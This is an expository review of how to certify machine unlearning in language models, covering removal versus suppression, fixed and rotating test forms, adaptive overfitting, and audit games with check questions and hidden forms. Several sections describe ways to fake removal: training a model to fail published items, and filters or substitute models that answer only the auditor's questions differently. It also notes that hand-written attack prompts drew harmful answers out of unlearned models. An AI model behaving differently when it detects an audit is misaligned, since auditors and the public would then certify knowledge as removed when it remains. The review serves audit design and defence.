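# Rotating and Automatically Generated Tests for Certifying Machine Unlearning

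## What a removal test measures and why its questions might need replacing

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or uses some chosen piece of knowledge. It is in demand because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors and newspapers have sued over copyrighted text in training sets, and governments worry that a chatbot could help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon. Deleting the documents from the company's servers doesn't remove what a language model learned from them. The model stores that in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can simply delete a sentence from them. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted material, which researchers call the forget set. For a large model, that costs far too much to do on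 request, so most methods adjust the finished model instead.

The usual way to check whether the adjustment worked is an exam. An auditor, meaning a regulator or another independent body, asks the model questions about the forget set and counts the right answers. The provider, the company or group that trained the model, wants that count to be low. Ignorance is easy to fake, unlike the knowledge a candidate has to show in an ordinary exam.

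### Removal and suppression

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers now use "unlearning" for two different results. In removal, the model behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. In suppression, the model still holds the knowledge but stops giving it in response to some questions. Training a model to reply "I don't know" or placing a filter in front of it counts as suppression, however reliably it works.

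Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely, using a harmless fact as an example. The question is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949, and the right answer is 1948. Let *Y* be the answer, treated as a random quantity, θ the weights after training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This means that if the WHO had been founded in 1949 and the training data had contained that year instead, the unlearned weights would be the same, apart from the usual randomness of training. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why the two years are so close together.

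In practice, the line between suppression and true forgetting is less clear. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, at which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, and treats true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger brings the answer back, and as erased if only further training does. RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, erases knowledge by that rule but mostly hides it by Deeb and Roger's. Whether RMU meets even the first rule's standard for erasure is open to doubt, since Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which hand-written attack prompts drew harmful answers out of RMU models without retraining.

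### What a certificate could claim

"Certified" already has a strict mathematical meaning in machine unlearning. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model falls in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that a model retrained without the data falls in it, plus δ. The same bound must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, no test can reliably tell the two models apart. This guarantee comes from a proof about the algorithm. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), most such proofs need a convex loss (an error surface with a single valley), which deep networks do not have.

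For a large language model, then, an auditor falls back on questions, and a certificate is a weaker thing: a statement that a named model has passed a stated removal test. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, would not grant it the name. On their account a passed test supports removal only for the conditions and times that the auditor tried, and a certificate needs a proof. Regulators are unlikely to wait for one, so it matters what the weaker statement asserts, and that depends on the test. Four tests recur in the literature:

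- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, consists of expert-written four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
- TOFU, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, has questions about 200 invented authors, whom a model first learns about and then has to forget in part.
- MUSE, from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, covers the removal of the Harry Potter books and of BBC news articles.
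- RWKU, from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, covers facts about 200 famous real people.

The weakest certificate would show only that a model scores low on the test. Guessing on a four-choice test earns about 25%, and Li and colleagues reason that a model near that level probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. But suppressing the knowledge without removing it produces the same score. A lower score also isn't always better. Yoon, Jun and No point out that a properly retrained model may still answer some of the questions, because the same facts appear elsewhere in its legitimate training data, while a model that refuses every question scores zero and resembles no retrained model.

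A stronger claim is that the model behaves like a retraining reference, a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. To test this, TOFU computes a "truth ratio" for each question, the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. It then tests statistically whether the ratios of the unlearned model and those of the reference could come from the same distribution. MUSE makes a similar comparison for traces of membership in the training data, and penalises a model that gives the deleted text an abnormally low probability as well as one that still gives it the high probability typical of training text. A reference is easy to produce for invented authors, because researchers add them in a short extra round of training. For hazardous biology, researchers would have to list every document that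 contributed and then retrain a frontier model, and neither WMDP nor RWKU attempts such retraining.

The third possible claim is resistance to recovery, which comes closest to the definition of removal. Deeb and Roger split independent facts into five parts, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four parts and test it on the fifth. Because the facts are independent, retraining on four parts cannot teach the model the fifth, so any accuracy that returns must come from knowledge still in the weights. With 2024 unlearning methods, including RMU, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts the models had learned in their main training. An RMU model could therefore be certified for low scores but fail certification for resistance to recovery. The recovery test also requires access to the weights, or at least permission to retrain the model. If the provider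 refuses, the auditor can only ask the model questions and assess its answers.

### Four ways a fixed test fails

An item is one test question with its correct answer and scoring rule, and a form is the set of items used in one round of testing. Each of the four standard tests is a single public form that never changes.

The crudest way to cheat on a removal test is to download its items, such as the WMDP questions, and train a model to get exactly those wrong. (Accidental leakage, a common problem with ordinary benchmarks, works against the provider here, because training on the right answers raises the score.) *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) shows how easily a model can be trained to fit a test, although the paper's purpose is to give users evidence of deletion. Its audit statistic is the gap between the log-probabilities that the original and unlearned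 models assign to an answer, averaged over the answer's words or word fragments. The method then trains the model on that statistic, pushing the gap past a fixed margin on the forget set and holding it near zero on everything else. Three unlearning methods that had done badly on the audit gained more than 0.30 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After such training, we should expect a wide gap whether or not the knowledge has gone.

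A provider can also lower its score on a form without training on any of the items. Tuning an unlearning method usually produces many versions of a model, and the provider can submit whichever scores lowest. Suppose that 50 versions would each answer 30% of such questions correctly on average, and that the form has 100 items. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If this variation were independent across versions, the lowest score would be around 20%, which is below the level of guessing, even though that version retains no less knowledge than the others. Versions of one model share much of this chance variation, so the real gain would be smaller. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that a provider could select results deliberately by running several checks and publishing only the flattering ones. A whole field can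 make the same kind of selection unintentionally. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still compares its new method with RMU by accuracy on the WMDP questions, and methods that happen to suit those questions will tend to stay in use.

The next failure lies in the unlearning method itself. Maini and colleagues worried from the start that an algorithm might change a model's outputs only around a particular query and so create "a false promise of unlearning". In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and concentrated on questions that ask for an author's full name. Then they gave the model a little harmless extra training, either on other questions about the same ten authors or on full-name questions about different authors. The full-name questions restored the forgotten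 names far more readily, although they contained none of them. In one setting, a few training steps on these questions were enough, while the other questions restored nothing. Most likely, unlearning had largely stopped the model from answering that form of question and left the names in place. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set into varied sentence structures before unlearning, the extra training restored much less.

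Last, the model or a filter around it may recognise the test. Tiwary and colleagues built a system, again in good faith, that shows how such a filter could work. In its second stage the *original* model drafts every reply, and a sampler rejects any draft that the audit statistic would flag and has the model try again without the offending words. The resulting replies look much like those of a model that never trained on the forget set, and the system's forgetting scores converge on those of the retrained reference. But the original model still has all the knowledge, and only the sampler keeps it from the user. This sampler reacts to forbidden content whoever asks, but a dishonest provider could build one that reacts only to the auditor's questions. A related technique has a similar weakness. Data owners plant hidden triggers in their own data and later check whether the model still responds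 to them, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues note earlier work showing that a dishonest provider can game that check.

Training a model to fail the published questions takes bad intent, and so does building a filter to detect the auditor. But picking the version with the best score is ordinary engineering practice, and a provider whose method has suppressed answers to one style of question may sincerely believe that the knowledge is gone. An auditor therefore has reason to doubt a fixed set of questions even when they trust the provider completely.

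### Three ways to refresh the questions

The obvious response is to stop reusing the same questions. Auditors can get new ones in three ways, and the founding of the WHO in 1948 illustrates what each would produce.

To rotate tests from a private pool, experts write a large stock of items in advance, keep it secret and draw a new form from it on a schedule or after each use. The spring form might contain "In which year did the WHO come into existence: 1946, 1947, 1948 or 1949?" and the autumn form "Which is older, the WHO or NATO?" (NATO dates from 1949.) Rotation directly addresses training on the items and selection by score, as long as the pool stays private. It doesn't help against suppression of a single phrasing unless the experts vary their phrasing.

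Procedural generation replaces the expert with fixed rules or templates and random contents. A program could hold the template "How many years after the founding of the WHO did this event take place?" and fill it from a table of dates: the launch of Sputnik in 1957 gives 9, and the first Moon landing in 1969 gives 21. The program can produce a nearly endless supply of questions and compute each answer. But a single template is the kind of surface pattern that unlearning can suppress, and this one also measures subtraction. The program can invent the facts too, as Deeb and Roger did with random names and birth years. Invented facts are certain to be independent of each other, but a model has to learn them before it can forget them. They therefore test the unlearning method, whereas a certificate concerns what a particular model already holds. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts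 learned in this extra round of training make unlearning look more robust than it is.

Model-written items are questions that a language model composes, usually from a source text or a list of facts. Given an encyclopaedia passage on the WHO, it might ask, "A student's essay places delegates of the WHO at the San Francisco conference of 1945. What is wrong with this?" Such items are already standard. GPT-4 wrote the questions in TOFU, MUSE and RWKU. For RWKU, Jin and colleagues then kept only the questions that an open model could answer before unlearning, and checked the remaining ones by hand. In each case the researchers generated the questions once and reused the same set, but an auditor could generate new ones for every round.

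Anyone who writes or generates new test items has to decide how far the forbidden fact extends, and different decisions will give different scores. This decision is easy to forget when the test is fixed. Yoon, Jun and No ask whether a model that has lost "Paris is the capital of France" should also fail to place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. The NATO question above raises the same difficulty, because a model might answer it correctly from a vague sense of the period without retaining the year 1948.

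Whether replacing the questions is worthwhile depends on evidence about four things. The most important is whether new questions detect models that have only learned to fail the old ones, and whether a provider can adapt to the new ones too. The second is cost, since WMDP's expert-written questions took more than $200,000 to develop and a rotating test would need such questions repeatedly. The third is comparability. If a model scores 31% in spring and its successor scores 27% in autumn, the successor may retain less of the targeted knowledge, or the autumn test may be harder. The fourth is whether automatically written questions have a recognisable style that a model or a filter could use to tell an auditor's question from a user's. When Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for fifty invented authors, it gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes",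 "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The researchers had to specify birthplaces, dates and title words to get variety.

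## Theory: how a reused test wears out and what a fresh one proves

A test score estimates the share of all questions in a domain that a model would answer correctly, using only its answers to the questions on the test form. The usual error bars hold if the auditor drew those questions at random and the provider settled on the model without knowing anything about them. The second condition fails as soon as the provider sees a score and lets it influence the next submission. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this problem adaptive overfitting. Each reported score reveals a little about the questions, even if the provider never sees them, and a model chosen or built with that information comes to perform better on the form than across the domain.

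### From lucky picks to leaked answers

The mildest case involves one round of scores. Suppose a provider has 20 equally good versions of an unlearned model, each of which would answer 35% of the four-option items in a domain correctly, and a version passes if it scores below 30%. All 20 take the same 200 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200), or 3.4 points. The lowest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, or about 28.7%, which is a pass. Any one version has only about a 6% chance of scoring below 30%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 70%. If the provider picks the version with the lowest score and it then takes a fresh form, we should expect it to score 35%, because it was lucky only with the old items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this gap between a winner's score and its performance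 on fresh data the winner's curse.

A fresh form fixes this only if the provider commits to one version before the auditor draws the items, and the auditor keeps count of the attempts. If each of the 20 versions were instead tested on its own fresh form, the scores would vary just as widely and the lowest would again be near 28.7%.

Picking the luckiest version is also a slow way to exploit a form. With 400 versions instead of 20, the expected lowest score falls only to about 25%. A provider can do much better by using the scores to build the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a "boosting attack" on a competition in which entrants answer yes-or-no questions and the organiser keeps the right answers secret. The attacker submits *k* lists of random answers, keeps those that happen to get more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them on every question.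 Each kept list agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than a coin would, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list beats chance by an amount that grows as √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. It would still score about 50% on fresh questions, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

In a removal audit, the provider submits a model rather than a list of answers and may never see the questions, but the attack still works. Allouah and Duchi (2026) carried it out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* using routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two language models by a random rule. Their attacker submits many routers, keeps those that do better on the leaderboard and combines them by majority vote. A provider could mix two versions of its own model in the same way, aiming for low scores rather than high ones.

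### Making one form last longer

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, compares how many items an auditor needs to answer *m* such requests for a score accurately. If the provider fixes all the submissions in advance, the number grows only with the logarithm of *m*. If each submission may depend on earlier scores and the auditor uses fresh items every time, it grows in proportion to *m*. Adding random noise to every reported score reduces the growth to roughly √*m*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do much better, because *n* items can answer only about *n*² adaptive requests. Two mechanisms from 2015 avoid that limit by revealing less.

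The first is the reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It needs an open dataset and a hidden one. In a removal audit, these could be a public practice form and a private form. For each submission, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the open score, and the provider learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget *B*. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

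With high probability, every answer is then within a chosen tolerance of the truth until *B* submissions have overfitted the open data. The total number of submissions can be exponential in the number of hidden items, as long as *B* grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items. The theorem assumes that the hidden items are independent random draws from one domain and that the provider reaches them only through the algorithm. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a dataset while revealing almost nothing about any single record. If no answer depends much on any one item, nobody can use the answers to fit a model to the items.

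Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem and the remedy on random data. They gave a simulated analyst 10,000 open and 10,000 hidden records, each with 10,000 random features and a label set by coin toss. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both datasets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. When the hidden set was reused in the ordinary way, the classifier scored over 63% on it, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though with looser settings than the proof requires. For 20 submissions, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's formula gives about 4.5 million hidden items, far more than any expert-written test could contain.

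Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism announces a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a competitor can trigger only about 20 new announcements however many models they submit, so they can learn little about the test from their scores. After *k* submissions, the error in the best announced score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whereas the boosting attack can make an ordinary leaderboard wrong by √(*k*/*n*). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on *n* from a power of 1/3 to 0.4 by randomising the procedure.

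The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. It too assumes independent random items, and in its simplest form it assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In an audit, those accounts would be affiliated companies that share their results. The Ladder also can't prevent the winner's curse on a short form. For *k* = 20 submissions and *n* = 200 items, the error bound is about 0.35, or 35 points, multiplied by an unstated constant. Blum and Hardt prove that an error on the order of √(log *k*/*n*) is unavoidable even if the competitor fixes every submission in advance.

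An auditor can reveal even less by replying only "pass" or "fail" and ending the process at the first pass. Every earlier reply is "fail", so the provider could have planned the whole series of submissions in advance. Dwork and colleagues use a more general form of this reasoning for a second algorithm, SparseValidate. The chance that some unfit model passes is then at most the number of attempts times the chance of one passing on each attempt. To keep the overall chance to 5% over 20 attempts, the auditor must limit the chance on each attempt to 0.25%. In the example above, that means either lowering the pass mark to about 25.5%, at which a model that only guessed would fail nearly half the time, or keeping the mark at 30% and lengthening the form to roughly 700 items.

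Reporting results by topic reveals much more about a test than reporting a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi consider a benchmark with several criteria, which users may weight as they like. Many more submissions can then count as the best for some user, and each of these releases information. The test size needed still grows only as log *k* when the number of criteria is fixed, but it grows as √*k* when that number is itself a multiple of log *k*. They tried their router attack on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the attacker saw the score profile of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion, the router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. An auditor who publishes separate marks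 for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity therefore wears out a form faster than one who gives a single verdict, although the effect should be modest with only three marks.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary developers overfit far less. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, which scores submissions on a public part of the test throughout a competition and on a private part only at the end. Some competitions drew up to 35,000 submissions. Public and private scores agreed closely, and where the top entries showed signs of overfitting, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions had very small test sets, in one case 90 public items, or a flawed split between the two parts. Roelofs and colleagues suggest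 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

Deliberate tuning on the test set also does little harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their training settings by either the test score or the score on a separate validation set. Choosing by the test score gave a real advantage on all five benchmarks, in some cases after trying only about three settings. But on the two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in more than 40% of runs. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark reported in detail, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The model rankings barely changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly found no such effect in about 60% of the searches it analysed.

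One likely reason, which Fregonara and colleagues take from earlier work, is that models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so 20 versions amount to far fewer than 20 independent draws. Another, offered by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who react only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

This evidence is more reassuring for leaderboards than for certificates. A leaderboard has to rank models correctly, which it can still do if every score is two points too high. A certificate depends on whether a score reaches a pass mark, so two extra points can change the result. Removal forms are also likely to have hundreds of items, not tens of thousands, and Fregonara and colleagues found the largest gains relative to noise on one of their smaller datasets. Finally, a provider whose certificate depends on a single reused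 form has a strong incentive to overfit it, whereas Kaggle's entrants had little reason to overfit the public test because they knew a private one would decide the prizes.

*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to a practice set after each round. This rotation requires one new test set per round.

### What a clean pass proves

Suppose the provider has committed to a version and the auditor draws a fresh form. Short-answer items work best here because a model can't get one in four right by guessing. If the model would still answer 5% of the items in the domain correctly, the chance that it gets all *n* randomly drawn items wrong is 0.95^*n*. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the model has at least a 95% chance of answering at least one of 59 fresh items correctly. To detect a remainder of 1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs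 299 items. If the auditor allows one right answer, as a lucky guess or as something a retrained model would also know, detecting a 5% remainder takes 93 items.

This conclusion applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the items. If every item asks for a date in the same phrasing, 59 wrong answers show that the model rarely gives the right date when asked that way. It may still give the same facts in response to a different question, in another language or after a little retraining. An average over a domain can also hide knowledge concentrated in a few topics. A model that has kept everything about one topic in a hundred, and nothing about the rest, would answer all 59 random items wrong about 55% of the time. If that topic is the dangerous one, the auditor should sample it separately.

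The calculation also applies to only one attempt. If a provider submits 20 versions that each retain 5% of the domain, and each takes its own fresh set of 59 items, the chance that at least one gets a clean pass is about 63%.

### Forms too small to fail anyone

The 59-item test places the burden of proof on the provider, since the auditor can't certify anything at the same confidence with a shorter form. Many statistical tests place the burden on the auditor instead, so a short form passes every provider. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, worked out exactly when this happens.

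Their screen compares *m* invented facts that a model was supposed to forget with *n* "probes", facts of the same kind that no model ever learned. For each fact, it measures how improbable the model finds the right answer, relative to the base model that never learned either set. If the forget facts are consistently less surprising than the probes by this measure, the model still holds some of them and the screen excludes it. The strongest evidence of remembering is when all *m* forget facts are less surprising than all *n* probes. If the model had forgotten the facts, this would happen by chance with probability 1/C(*m*+*n*, *m*), where C(*m*+*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *m*+*n*. That is the smallest p-value the exact rank test can produce, however much the model remembers.

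An auditor who screens *K* candidate models together, and wants at most a probability α of wrongly excluding any of them, has to demand stronger evidence against each one. Under the standard correction that Yang and Yeung use, the strongest result must reach a p-value of α/*K*. It follows that the screen can exclude no candidate at all unless

C(*m*+*n*, *m*) ≥ *K*/α.

With 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 400. Yang and Yeung used four forget facts. With four probes, C(8, 4) is only 70, and the screen excluded 0 of 820 candidates. With 16 probes, C(20, 4) is 4,845, and it excluded 498 of the same 820. Both cases used the same models and differed only in the number of probes. Eight probes would have been just enough to satisfy the condition, since C(12, 4) is 495. Probes are also easier to add than forget facts, because the auditor only has to run the models on them, whereas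 extra forget facts change what the model had to learn.

Meeting the condition makes an exclusion possible, but the test can still miss a faint remainder of the facts. Yang and Yeung therefore read a pass as meaning only that a model is "not demonstrably retaining" them. They also checked the 322 survivors against a stricter standard, and only 28% met it. That standard required positive evidence that a model treated the forget facts like facts it had never learned, to within the variation between retraining runs. A certificate should rest on that kind of evidence, because otherwise a provider benefits from every weakness in the test.

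### Why outputs alone may never be enough

So far the candidates have been models that some unlearning method produced in good faith. Yang and Yeung also argue that if the candidate can be any model, no finite list of questions can certify removal using only the model's outputs. They don't write this argument out as a theorem, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the auditor has a fixed list of *N* questions, which a retraining reference should pass. A second model could give the reference's outputs on those questions and the original model's outputs on everything else. The auditor would see the same outputs from both, so any rule that passes the reference also passes the second model, which still has the knowledge. Adding questions to the list only gives the second model more outputs to copy. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, deliberate suppression that left the knowledge intact passed all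 the output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

The paper limits its argument to an auditor who has no retraining reference, sees only outputs and has to consider every possible model. The argument doesn't rule out certification for an auditor who can inspect or retrain the weights, knows how the provider trained the model, or can narrow the possible models to those produced by known unlearning methods. It also leaves open what an auditor can achieve by choosing questions at random or in response to earlier answers.

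Deeb and Roger's recovery test needs access to the weights, while an audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues needs access to the training process. In each run, the auditor secretly picks some batches of data, has the algorithm train on them and then unlearn them, and tries to guess from the finished model which batches they were. Guesses that are reliably better than chance disprove a claimed bound on ε, the measure of how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Methods with a mathematical proof survived the audit. For methods without one, it often showed that ε was above 50, which is no guarantee. The audit can refute a claim but not confirm it, and it requires many complete rounds of training, which nobody could afford for a frontier model.

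The second model in the finite-query argument works because its maker knows the list of questions. A rotating test can prevent this by drawing questions at random. If the auditor draws 59 short-answer items from a large domain only after the provider has submitted the model, the provider must suppress the answers to more than 95% of the domain to have even a 5% chance of passing every item. As long as the model treats users' questions and the auditor's alike, ordinary users who asked such questions would also get almost nothing out of it.

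## Theory: a provider that can tell which questions are the audit

A random draw protects the auditor only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user, and often the provider can tell them apart. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) that regulators usually announce an audit or are easy to detect. The questions may also come from one account, in one batch, on subjects that few customers raise. A provider that notices this can give the auditor different answers from everybody else without seeing the questions in advance, much as Meta reportedly cleaned up the results of the particular ad searches that Japanese regulators ran.

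### The audit game

Researchers treat this as a game. The auditor publishes a pass rule, such as answering at most 5% of short-answer items correctly, and sends the provider the items. The provider reads them, works out how its model would score and decides what to send back. The provider wins if it passes without changing the model its customers use. For unlearning, Xue and colleagues assume a stronger opponent, who controls the whole training process, can alter its logs and can fine-tune the final model to pass the check.

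Most of the mathematics comes from fairness audits, which test whether an automated system approves two groups of people at similar rates. Applying it to unlearning is an inference, and some results transfer much better than others.

The most basic result transfers easily from fairness auditing to unlearning. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who can question a system only through an official audit interface. If no set of answers could satisfy the pass rule, every provider fails and the audit is useless. If some set of answers does satisfy it, a dishonest provider can send that set. A provider with a compliant system might have sent the same answers, so the auditor can't detect the lie from them and has certified only the interface, not the model behind it.

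In a simulation, a model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, but the rule required 80%. The provider passed the audit by changing about 32% of the negative predictions for women to positive ones, only on the audit interface.

The proof doesn't depend on fairness, so it should also hold for unlearning, where lying is easier. A provider faking fairness must work out which answers to change and how many, while one faking ignorance can forward the auditor's questions to another model that never trained on the forget set. New questions don't help the auditor, because the substitute model can't answer those either.

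The remedy is a second source of answers that the provider doesn't control, such as an ordinary customer account. The two sources needn't match perfectly, because the auditor estimates how often they would disagree if the provider were honest and flags manipulation only when they disagree significantly more often. In the income simulation, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues matched records by guessing people's gender from their first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor still detected the manipulation with 70% probability by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries.

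Audits of language models need the same tolerance, because a model's answers to the same question often vary in wording and sometimes in substance. If an honest service gave contradictory answers to 5.8% of questions, 127 comparisons would produce about seven mismatches on average, and 13 or more in only about 3% of audits. The auditor has to measure that rate independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider allowed to supply the rate can declare one high enough to hide its lies.

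An auditor can learn more through a customer account when testing for removal than when testing for fairness. A single correct answer to an unguessable question shows that the model still contains the fact, whereas a single approval is little evidence of fairness. But public services often refuse dangerous questions outright, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model behind the filter still contains the answer. An auditor who asks hundreds of such questions from one account will also probably attract attention.

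### Check questions

An auditor can also plant known cases in the form itself. Godinot and colleagues call them canaries, and they work as check questions: items for which the auditor already knows what the provider's real system answers. If the official answer to one of them differs, the auditor has caught a manipulation. The probability of this is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

A form contains *n* items, *k* of which are check questions. The provider falsifies *m* answers and has probability *q* of failing to recognise any given check question. A check question exposes the provider if the provider fails to recognise it, with probability *q*, and falsifies its answer, with probability *m*/*n*. The provider escapes if none of the *k* check questions exposes it.

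Suppose a short-answer form has 400 items, the model would answer 100 of them correctly, and it passes only if it gets 20 or fewer right. The provider must then falsify at least 80 answers. With 20 check questions that look like all the others (*q* = 1), the auditor detects this about 99% of the time. If the provider recognises four in five check questions (*q* = 0.2), the detection rate falls to 56%. If it recognises all of them (*q* = 0), it can answer them honestly and falsify only other answers, so the auditor never detects it.

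Replacing the check questions changes none of these figures unless the new ones are harder to recognise. An auditor could write 400 new questions every month and still never catch a provider that recognises them by their style or sender. New questions stop a provider from preparing answers in advance, but a provider that can identify the audit as it happens doesn't need to prepare.

The formula also assumes that the provider recognises each check question independently of the others. If all 20 share one giveaway, the provider will recognise either all of them or none. With an 80% chance that it recognises them all, the chance of detection is about 20% instead of 56%.

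Good check questions are hard to find in an audit of removal. In a fairness audit, the auditor can collect them by querying the public service. But if the public service refuses questions about pathogens, the auditor can't get known answers on that subject from it. Check questions about harmless biology won't help, because the provider can answer those honestly and falsify only its answers to dangerous ones. Customers with approved access to an unfiltered version might be able to supply check questions about pathogens.

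### Hiding the form in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that conceals which questions count:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them, stores the answers in a database and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest. This commits the provider, because the auditor can later detect any change to the stored answers.
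3. The auditor secretly draws a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer combines the request with the whole database, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor fetched, and the auditor sees no others.
4. The auditor applies the pass rule to the subset and compares the check questions in it with their known answers.

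The main theorem estimates how much a provider must now falsify. Let *d* be the true difference between two groups' approval rates and *t* the largest difference the auditor accepts. In an ordinary audit, the provider has to change at least (*d* − *t*) × *n*_min decisions, where *n*_min is the size of the smaller group in the form. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups and one percentage point to hide, that is just two decisions. When the form is hidden, the provider can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

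(*d* − *t* + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*_min)) × *N*_min

decisions, where *N*_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The number grows because the provider must now alter answers across the whole candidate set. The square root is a safety margin: the auditor's draw might happen to look less fair than the full set, so the provider has to overcorrect. This number of changes is enough to pass, but it may not be the smallest that would do, and a provider willing to gamble can falsify less.

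Retrieval takes little time and bandwidth. With one gibibyte of stored answers, each request took about 0.12 seconds and less than a megabyte of traffic. With eight gibibytes, each took 3.6 seconds and about 2.5 megabytes. The provider's main work is answering the extra candidates.

Godinot and colleagues estimated the protocol's benefit by applying their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming a provider that wanted to hide half of its unfairness. The candidate set was twice the size of the form, and *q* was 0.8. The protocol roughly doubled the detection rate. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the rate for race rose from 37% to 60% when the auditor had 20 check questions. On a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, an auditor with 50 check questions still caught under 3% of manipulations.

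These figures depend heavily on how cautious the provider is. In all seven cases, the safety margin in the theorem was larger than the difference the auditor would accept, so the provider could not guarantee its target of an 80% chance of passing. In the calculation, it therefore removed all of its unfairness instead of half, which doubled the share of falsified answers and roughly doubled the chance of detection. A provider willing to pass only about half the time could remove half, and each check question would then be no more likely to expose it than in an ordinary audit.

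### What changes when the test is about removal

The hidden draw probably helps much less in a removal audit. Suppose the auditor secretly draws 400 items from 2,000 candidates, the earlier model can answer a quarter of the candidates, and passing again requires at most 20 correct answers. To pass with about 95% probability, the provider has to falsify about 426 of the model's 500 correct answers, or 21% of the whole set, compared with 20% in the ordinary audit. With 20 check questions and *q* = 0.2, the chance of detection rises only from 56% to 58%.

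The provider can also falsify its answers to all 500 candidate questions. In a fairness audit, changing too many decisions creates a gap in the other direction, but a simple pass mark for removal sets no lower limit on the score, so the provider could have the substitute model answer every candidate question without knowing which ones count. Hiding which questions are on the form therefore can't replace check questions that the provider doesn't recognise.

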